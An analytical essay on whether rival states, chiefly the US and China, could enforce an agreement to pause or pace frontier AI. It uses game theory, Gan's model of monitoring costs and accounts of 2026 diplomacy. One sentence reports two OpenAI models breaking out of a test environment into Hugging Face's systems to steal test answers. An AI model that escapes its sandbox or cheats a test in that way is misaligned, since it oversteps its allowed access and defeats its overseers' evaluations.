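# Enforcement costs and the incentive to cheat on an international AI agreement

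## What an AI agreement would require of rival states

Rival states could agree to limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and their successors. No such agreement exists. An agreement would most need the United States and China, which lead the field and already compete over trade, chips and military power. Each would give up something valuable, relying on the other's promise, and would want to know whether the other was keeping it.

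The argument for restraint usually starts with the automation of AI research. AI systems do a growing share of designing and training their successors, and each generation might build the next one faster than people can check it. The American think tank IFP names three dangers that it calls hard to evaluate but plausible: new capabilities in fields such as virology, where attack may advance faster than defence; loss of control over AI systems; and a concentration of power in whichever company pulls ahead. The main objection to an agreement is that, even granting these dangers, states could not make each other comply without giving up more than compliance is worth.

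### What states might limit

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations over weeks or months. Compute means these chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they draw. Because compute is physical, negotiators can count it. States could cap the number of arithmetic operations in any single training run, or the number of chips that each side may own or devote to training. They could also restrict the research experiments through which staff, and increasingly AI models, find better methods for building more capable systems.

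A cap on training runs doesn't restrict research, and better methods get more capability from the same number of operations, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap just to hold capabilities steady. A cap on chips also slows research, since experiments need chips, but it hurts hospitals and banks that only want to use an existing model. A restriction on research directly addresses what the parties fear, but it is the hardest rule to write down, and some of the forbidden work may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

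Even AI companies have not agreed among themselves on what a common standard should govern. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists three things it might cover: the capabilities of models, the allocation of computing power, or how a company divides its resources between deploying current models and developing new ones. In mid-September, Leicht had seen little substantive engagement with this choice from most of the industry.

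Most of the recent proposals are for pacing, which would slow work on more capable AI rather than stop it as a pause would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. IFP finds the word vague and offers a more structured definition, in which policymakers would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one, incentives would move its compute and staff either into spreading existing AI through the economy or into research that makes further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster under this kind of pacing than it does today.

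A pause is easier for a rival to verify than pacing, because any large training run violates it. Under pacing the same run may be lawful, so the rival has to find out how fast the work is going, what it is for, and what share of the available chips it uses. IFP's version of pacing would require an outsider to distinguish compute that serves customers from compute that trains successor models, often in buildings where the same chips can do both. That leaves room for states to quietly divert money, chips or staff from permitted work to racing. But a pause requires each state to give up far more, which makes breaking it more tempting.

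Equal limits also affect the two sides differently. A pause keeps the state with less advanced AI behind its rival. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), American calls for a slowdown came across in China as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Suppose two states each promise to train no model on more than 50,000 chips at once. Inspectors from one state visit a data centre in the other, count 80,000 chips and copy the electricity records. This is monitoring, which means collecting information on what the other party is doing. The count alone proves little, since the operator may have split the chips between two permitted training runs or used half of them to answer customers' questions. The next step is verification, in which analysts at home study the records and judge whether the host state has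 kept its promise. If they conclude that it has not, their government must choose a response, such as demanding that the operator stop the run, cutting off chip sales, restarting its own training or threatening something worse. Enforcement consists of monitoring, verification and the response to a violation.

Public debate tends to treat collecting information, interpreting it, and responding to violations as one task, although any of them can fail while the others work. A government may have excellent records but be unable to decide what they mean. It may also be certain of a violation but have no response that it dares to use. Even apart from politics, verification is an immature field. In Leicht and Singer's exchange, Singer calls its science "nascent" and says that nobody yet knows clearly what is technically possible.

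### Four outcomes for two states

How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on what the parties want. In the simplest case, two states each choose either to restrain themselves or to race.

| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains itself | Mutual restraint: neither gains on the other, and both have time to deal with the risks | A restrains alone: B takes the lead |
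| State A races | A races alone: A takes the lead | Mutual racing: both bear the cost and danger, and neither is sure of the lead |

There is little dispute about the bottom of each state's ranking. The worst outcome is to hold back while the rival races. Mutual racing is better than that, though costly and dangerous. The disagreement concerns the top, and it yields two different situations:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, each state ranks racing alone first, then mutual restraint, then mutual racing, then restraining alone.
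- In a trust dilemma, each state ranks mutual restraint first, then racing alone, then mutual racing, then restraining alone.

Only the order of the two best outcomes differs, but that changes the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, if State A expects State B to restrain itself, A prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. If A expects B to race, it prefers mutual racing to restraining alone. So A races whatever it expects, B reasons the same way, and they end in mutual racing, although both would have preferred mutual restraint.

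In the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, state A prefers restraint if it expects state B to show restraint, but races if it expects B to race, for fear of restraining alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can therefore both last, since neither state would gain by changing course alone. Two states that both want restraint may still race because each misjudges the other's intentions.

An agreement between states in a prisoner's dilemma has to remove the reward for secretly resuming restricted development. Information alone is not enough, because a state that is certain its rival has stopped still prefers to race. A penalty could make racing alone worse for a state than mutual restraint. Early detection could also work if the compliant state then resumes its own development, because both states would then be racing, which the cheater likes less than the agreement. But the compliant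 state has to detect the cheating, decide that it is a violation and respond before the cheater's secret advance becomes decisive.

States in a trust dilemma need reassurance more than punishment. Monitoring that gives each side reasonable confidence in the other may be enough, and a state that intends to comply has a reason to let inspectors in, since it wants its rival to believe it. But the worst outcome for a state is still to show restraint while its rival does not, and if that outcome is bad enough, even a small doubt may start a race. Working out how much doubt would do so requires estimates of how much better or worse each outcome is, not just the order in which states rank them.

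The two states may also rank the outcomes differently. If A faces a trust dilemma and B faces a prisoner's dilemma, A will expect B to race and will race too. Neither government can inspect the other's preferences, so a cautious negotiator would design enforcement for the party more tempted to cheat, and might pay for more enforcement than either party's real intentions require.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma because no single lab can risk slowing down alone. But slowing down alone is also a bad outcome in an assurance game, so the two are easy to confuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company or state would keep going even if it were sure that its rivals had stopped, whereas in an assurance game it would stop too.

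### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Between July and November 2026, company staff, company leaders and governments produced five initiatives relevant to an AI agreement. None provides for one state to inspect another or sets a penalty for a state that breaks its commitments. Two include outside checks on AI companies.

The first was "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter of 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the count later passed 1,300. The letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment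 and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Their request implies that the means of enforcement do not exist. Their letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Like the Axios headline, this description fits a trust dilemma as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

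The company leaders went further in September. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September and called for an actual slowdown, in three steps that need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
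3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

The first step in Amodei's outline does involve real inspection, but of companies rather than states. The third step would require states to check each other. Amodei acknowledges that compliance would be difficult to verify, and he does not name a penalty. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's essay and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slower development.

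Both governments rejected the idea within days. President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry called the American discussion "fear-mongering". Taken at face value, Trump's remark implies that he ranks racing alone first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The Chinese reply is harder to interpret, because a government that suspects a scheme to hold it back would refuse under either ranking. Singer thinks the reply probably reflects geopolitics rather than a permanent position, and that Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

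During President Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China established a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other.

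Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps by which rivals reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan says they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, would not restrain either country's AI development, and are not arms control. Such measures might help in a trust dilemma, where misjudgement causes the harm, but they would do little about a state that wants to race whatever its rival does.

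IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines with China and to prepare verification measures. The White House has shown little interest in doing so. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote after the visit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) stresses their differences, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent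 says* (2026) reports him saying that both leaders want a human involved in any major military operation. Bessent described no inspections or penalties, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

A promise of this kind governs how armed forces use AI, so a state could honour it in full and still race to train ever more capable models. Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

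The British proposal is the newest and the least settled. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The expert checks would again be inspections of developers. The proposal includes no inspections between states, no cap on compute or research, and no penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are also due to hold their next talks.

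## The case that enforcement would cost more than an agreement is worth

The pessimistic argument about enforcement has four premises:

1. If one state pauses and its rival secretly carries on, the rival gains a lead of great military and economic value.
2. AI development is hard to see from outside, so a state can carry on in secret.
3. Monitoring close enough to make secret development a bad bet is expensive.
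4. A state will pay for monitoring only up to the amount it gains from mutual restraint.

If adequate monitoring costs any state more than that state gains from restraint, the state will refuse the agreement, or sign it and race anyway.

The conclusion depends on the cost of monitoring and the gain from restraint, but people who make the argument in public rarely estimate either. They mostly defend the first two premises, which aren't enough on their own. A secret programme could be tempting and well hidden and still not be worth the risk, if the consequences of discovery were severe enough. In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published a model that combines all four premises and calculates when an agreement fails.

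### Who makes the argument

The first two premises appear together in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that help build their successors. Anthropic argues that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs have many ordinary uses. It calls the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Anthropic doesn't conclude that a pause is impossible; it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, and it wants to help build the means of checking. It worries partly about time, since states took decades to build the inspections and trust behind agreements like the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

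Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But a secret programme under a monitored agreement might gain only several months before the other side found out, and the comparison doesn't show how much a lead that short would be worth.

The argument that cheating would be easy to hide rests on how little an inspector can learn by looking. Uranium's enrichment level is evidence of its purpose, because a bomb needs much more highly enriched uranium than a power station does. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no physical traces, so an inspector in a data centre would struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge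 and Hochberg, 2026) adds that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change in the inventory for an inspector to find. This is a good objection to rules about how people use a finished model, but it has less force against a cap on chips or on the size of training runs, because inspectors would at least have something to count.

Dodge and Hochberg doubt that governments can keep count of chips either. They cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than fifty tender documents in which at least eleven Chinese entities sought to use restricted American chips through cloud services. Both examples show gaps in export controls. They are weaker evidence about a treaty under which inspectors could enter declared sites, because a smuggler has to get past a customs officer only once, while a frontier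 training programme has to keep thousands of chips running for months.

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Goldstein (2026) gives the broadest description of what a monitoring budget would have to cover, but no figure for the cost. Goldstein considers a pause unenforceable without control of the AI supply chain, including physical means of verification, and counts this requirement as a barrier. The chain runs from designers such as Nvidia to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates chip manufacturing. But a supply chain this concentrated also leaves inspectors with few companies to monitor, and Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse treat its concentration as a reason to think that states could govern compute.

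Some holders of the argument think that the rival's intentions make the cost irrelevant. According to Dodge and Hochberg, China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". American law would make American companies obey a treaty, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would see to it that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in AI models and chips, so slowing everyone else while it speeds up would help it. They conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China the inputs. Their evidence on intentions comes from Chinese conduct in trade, and from German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties. A government that wanted a treaty in order to cheat on it would presumably have welcomed the American proposals for a slowdown in September, but Beijing dismissed them as fear-mongering. The policy they recommend also requires governments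 to keep track of chips, which is the task they think a treaty could not manage. (It does have the advantage that a policy of denial can be worthwhile even when it leaks.)

In an interview that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote, Vice President J.D. Vance was unsure whether the United States would pause even if the risks became intolerable, and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" In a trust dilemma, reliable assurance that China would also pause would be enough to permit a U.S. pause.

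Amodei became more open to pacing AI development during 2026. In January he thought that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped, and he saw no way to persuade them otherwise, given the value of the technology and the lack of any real means of enforcement. He proposed to slow them by denying them chips. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted to slow down and seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls. Pacing is harder for a rival to verify than the pause he rejects.

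### Gan's leader and follower

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks whether an agreement to pause could survive the temptation to cheat. One of Gan's targets is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

In Gan's model, a leading state and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI while they continue safety research. The pause begins when the leader's models can automate machine-learning engineering. From that point, a state working at full speed would need 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

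Suppose the leader pauses honestly and the follower secretly carries on. One might expect it to catch up in six months, but in Gan's calibration it takes 12. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it learns from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6 percent, and at first it supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows there is less left to learn, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. If that research runs at a steady speed a, the gap is G and diffusion closes a share δ of it each month, the follower catches up in

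ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

The leader's response window, w, is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan's main example sets the restart time to zero, so w is 12 months when the pause begins. The lag and the catch-up time are judgments Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the share of diffusion.

### Four payoffs

Each state can end up in one of four positions, with a payoff for each.

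| Payoff | What happens | Value in Gan's example |
|---|---|---|
| T | The state breaks out while its rival stays paused | 3.2 |
| C | Both restrain themselves | 2.5 |
| R | Both race | 1.0 |
| S | The state stays paused while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Gan's payoffs have the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma. Gan assumes that each state values its survival at 1 and control of the strategic position at 4, and that the two share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither state develops more capable AI, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each state therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both develop. If one state breaks out successfully, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the state that paused gets 0.8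 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The gain from restraint, C − R, is therefore 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money that neither state spends on racing. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of 1 and 4. The example shows how the parts of the argument fit together, and its dates are not forecasts.

### The least monitoring that deters

The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, m, which is the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make against a cheating state. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each state pays ηm in advance, where η (eta) is the cost of one unit of monitoring (27 in the example). Each then decides whether to comply or cheat. Findings arrive at random. If one arrives within the response window, the compliant state can restart its own programme, and both states end up racing. Otherwise, the breakout succeeds.

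A state that is thinking of cheating compares two payoffs. The chance that inspectors find nothing in w months is e^(−mw), so cheating on a compliant rival yields on average

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Compliance yields C. Each state has already paid for the monitoring whatever it does, so that cost drops out of the comparison. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R.

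Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

Gan calls ξ (xi) the breakout temptation. It is the natural logarithm of the gain from a successful breakout divided by the gain from mutual restraint, with both gains measured relative to racing. In the example, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, so with a 12-month window m must be at least 0.0319. If a state preferred mutual restraint even to a successful breakout, as in a trust dilemma, ξ would be negative and no deterrence would be needed.

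The fourth premise sets the upper limit. A state accepts the agreement only if restraint, less the cost of monitoring, is worth at least as much as racing, which means that m can be no more than (C − R)/η. Here that is 1.5/27, or 0.0556. An agreement can hold if the least monitoring that deters is no more than the most that either state will pay for:

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η.

At the start of the pause, the agreement in the example is worth more than it costs to enforce. Each state would get 1.0 from racing. The agreement adds 1.5 to that and adequate monitoring costs 0.86, which leaves each state with 1.64.

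A 32 percent chance of catching a cheater within the window would be enough to deter cheating, even though inspectors would need about 31 months on average to find anything. This is because a cheater loses more if it is caught than it gains if it succeeds. Discovery lowers its payoff from 2.5 to 1.0, while success raises it only to 3.2.

A defence ministry may not find this reassuring. If the rival cheats anyway, through miscalculation or because it values control more than anyone thought, the breakout succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require ln(10)/12, or 0.192, findings a month and cost each state 5.2, more than three times the whole gain from restraint. Even if the two states spent the entire gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed about half the time. Enforcement therefore looks much more expensive to a government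 that wants to be confident of stopping cheating than to one that wants to make it unprofitable. Pessimists who call verification almost impossible usually have the stricter standard in mind.

Deterrence also requires the compliant state to act on what it learns. In the example it will, because racing is worth 1.0 to it, compared with 0.6 for waiting while the rival breaks out.

Even then, it is still an equilibrium for both sides to race, because sufficient monitoring only turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Negotiators can use Gan's condition to determine when restraint is possible, but two governments that distrust each other could meet it and still race.

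### Why the price rises during a pause

The agreement becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts, even if both states comply perfectly. Neither state's AI improves during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But companies keep installing chips, partly to serve customers, and in the example compute doubles every six months. That is close to Goldstein's estimate that AI computing capacity has grown more than 300 percent a year since 2022. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, but a follower that begins to cheat in month 18 is still as far behind as one that began in month 0 and takes less time to catch up.

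Gan's results for a pause of 36 months are as follows.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings per month) | Cost to each state | Value of restraint after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

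Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for the monitoring, even though they could still deter cheating. The two limits meet in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

The date is very sensitive to the unit cost of monitoring, which Gan set at 27 for illustration. At half that cost, a window of only 3.45 months is enough, and the agreement can hold through month 31.8. After that, the model no longer applies because the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. At double the cost, the states would need a window of 13.79 months but have only 12, so the agreement can never start. The break-even cost at the beginning of the pause is 47, about 1.7 times Gan's figure. Whether the pessimistic argument is right therefore depends on where the cost falls within a fairly narrow range.

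The last date also moves earlier if the leader needs time to restart its programme, from month 18.9 to 14.8 with a one-month delay and to 10.9 with a two-month delay. Faster growth in compute, with a doubling every three months, also brings the date to month 10.9. When Gan doubles the length of the full-speed climb to the most advanced AI from 18 to 36 months, the date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

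These results count against a five-year pause, such as Plan A's, and against any treaty with a fixed inspection standard. A rule that inspectors must detect cheating within ten months would be good enough at the start, when the leader has 12 months to respond. After a year of full compliance, the leader has only 8.61 months, so inspectors could meet the standard and still report a breakout after it had succeeded. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, or an earlier end to the pause.

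A limit on chips would address the cause of the shrinking window more directly. The window shrinks only because compute grows, so in Gan's equations a pause that also froze each side's stock of chips would keep it from closing. But a cap on chips would burden ordinary users of AI, and the states would have to worry about hidden chips as well as hidden training runs.

### Rivals of nearly equal strength

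In Gan's main example, the follower is far weaker than the leader. It depends mostly on diffusion, and its own research matches what it could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. A follower that relies more on its own research doesn't slow down as it closes the gap. Gan keeps the lag at six months and reduces the share of diffusion.

| The follower's progress at the start | Response window at the start (months) | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
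|---|---|---|
| 81 percent from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61 percent from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41 percent from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| All from its own research, at the leader's earlier pace | 6.0 | never |
| All from its own research, with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | never |

If the United States and China had equal compute, deterrence would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could still start if the unit cost were halved, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough. Goldstein says China is determined to erase the American advantage in compute. If it does, the United States would have less time to respond to cheating and would need to pay for more monitoring.

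Between states with equally capable AI, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so the window is zero and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. An agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan asks how large a lead, in months of full-speed progress, would leave the other state unable to recover. If six months is decisive, the agreement can't start. If nine months is decisive, it can hold until month 5.7, and if twelve, until month 12.4. If a cheater has to complete the entire 18-month climb, the agreement can hold until month 22.8. The pessimists' first premise matters most here, because an agreement between equals should be expected to fail if a lead of a few months is decisive, but not necessarily if a decisive lead takes more than a year.

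The main example also fixes the follower's time to respond to a breakout by the leader at 12 months, however many chips the leader installs. If that time shrinks as well, and a leader's breakout is decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

The date also depends on which state expects to do better in an open race. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of the control instead of half, the follower would gain less from the agreement and more from cheating, and the agreement could hold only until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it could hold only until month 2.9. If the follower instead expected to win 55 percent, it would have less reason to cheat, and the agreement could hold until month 25.7.

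This complicates Amodei's combination of export controls and coordination. Restricting the follower's chips or protecting the leader's research lengthens the window, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. In Gan's simulations, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by 25 percent raises its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months. But if the same controls lead the follower to expect to do badly in an open race, it will be more tempted to cheat. Gan varies the two effects separately and doesn't say which would be larger.

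### Making restraint worth more

States can also raise the value of the agreement. In the main example, each state continues its own safety research during the pause, and the follower learns at half the leader's rate. Gan considers an agreement that commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors to check that it does. The extra safety exists only while both comply, so it makes restraint more valuable without making a breakout or a race more attractive.

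In the simulation, matched safety research over a 36-month pause cuts the overall risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoff example. The value of restraint rises from 2.5 to 2.6, which lowers the temptation to cheat and increases what each state will pay for monitoring. The necessary window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Each further percentage point of risk removed lets the agreement hold about two months longer.

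Inspecting the safety research would also add to the cost of monitoring. The later date is still an improvement as long as the unit cost of monitoring stays below 34.2, which is 27 percent above the original. That margin might be enough if the inspectors who verify the pause could check the safety programme on the same visits, but the programme would consist largely of research, which the follower would have to open to people from a rival state.

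### When the threat to restart is not credible

The risks in the payoff example are much milder than those in the scenario behind it. Gan means the example to show the stakes as governments see them. In the scenario, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause that both states keep.

Such a large difference at first makes the agreement impossible to sustain, even though each state has so much to gain from it. Deterrence depends on the leader's willingness to restart when it catches the follower cheating. In the payoff example, restarting recovers strategic value of 0.6 × ½ × 4 = 1.2, and the extra spending and risk subtract 0.8. If racing means an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the recovered value is only 0.2 × ½ × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the extra spending alone. The leader would then rather let the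 follower overtake it. The follower can work this out in advance, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The window is already shrinking by then, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The states would somehow have to get through the first half-year without a credible threat.

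Gan also tries lower risks, taken from the scenario itself, in which full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and a race between the two states carries a 28 percent chance. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but restraint is worth less, so the states will pay for less monitoring. The agreement can hold only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 at half the cost. Month 18.9 is therefore a fairly generous result, and Gan's model supports the pessimists more with these risks than it does in the main example.

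The size of the gain also depends on whether the danger ends for everyone once one state builds the most advanced AI. The 2.3 percent figure assumes that it does, perhaps because that state can then defend against the other's mistakes. On that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 percent. If the other state's programme continues and remains dangerous, the risk is 79 percent after the same pause, compared with 99 percent in a race. Because most of the risk would remain even with a pause, a state would have less reason to pay for inspectors.

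### Costs and errors outside the model

Gan's unit cost covers only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out the transparency cost, which is the harm a state suffers when inspection reveals secrets a rival can use. The total cost could therefore be well above what states spend on inspectors.

Several of the model's simplifications make the agreement look easier to enforce. Every finding is true and both governments see it, so there are no false alarms or disputes over evidence. In practice, a state might restart its programme over a false alarm, or hesitate over a real violation when the evidence was ambiguous. Gan also checks for a catastrophe only at the end of the period. If one could strike earlier, or if governments cared more about the near future, a late discovery would hurt the cheater less and deterrence would need more monitoring.

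Other simplifications weaken the pessimistic result. The model covers a single round of decisions, whereas states that expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose by cheating. It also assumes that a state loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that pauses for all 36 months, but the leader then restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. If all that matters is who reaches the most advanced AI first, this follower gains nothing by cheating, and there is no need to deter it. The pessimistic result holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it militarily before the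 leader caught up.

Finally, the formula assumes that both states know the response window. Nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit by calculating how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse observe that there is no mature science of predicting AI improvements, so the equivalent calculation would be largely guesswork. To be safe, negotiators would have to plan for the shortest plausible window, and halving their estimate would double the monitoring they had to pay for.

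## The case that restraint serves each state's own interest

The states in Gan's main example need watching because they prefer a successful breakout to mutual restraint. Several researchers argue that advanced AI instead puts states in a trust dilemma, because winning is worth less than governments think, or is more dangerous to the winner.

### What the winner would get

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to calls for the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task. The case for racing depends on assuming that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect the race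 to be disastrous.

A decisive advantage over a nuclear power has to include some way of defeating its nuclear deterrent. A rival that understood this would regard a project to gain such an advantage as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres and chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The leading state could try to hide the project, but its size would make that hard. If the rival's spies could steal the research, the rival would have less reason to attack, but the leading state would then have no decisive lead. A rival might also hold back because it expected to win the race, but only if the race were so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

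The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. A system that could overwhelm the strongest armies could do enormous damage if its developers lost control of it. And a lead is decisive only if capabilities improve too fast for other states to match, which would leave researchers very little time to develop methods of control.

Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its AI would face a problem at home. Whoever ran the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as the country had over its rivals. Katzke and Futerman think this could end American democracy. That risk gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it is a weaker reason for the officials who would hold the power, and weaker still for a government that already concentrates power. The argument about war applies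 to these officials and governments too, because it follows from what advocates of racing believe the winner would gain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone (their printed table transposes the 2 and the 0). If p is the probability that the rival restrains itself, a state does at least as well by restraining itself when

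10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p),

which means that p must be at least 1/9. A government could be almost 89 percent sure that its rival was cheating and still keep the agreement. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement.

Another example in the same paper leads to a much stricter requirement. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad, it will build, even though it would prefer that nobody did. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

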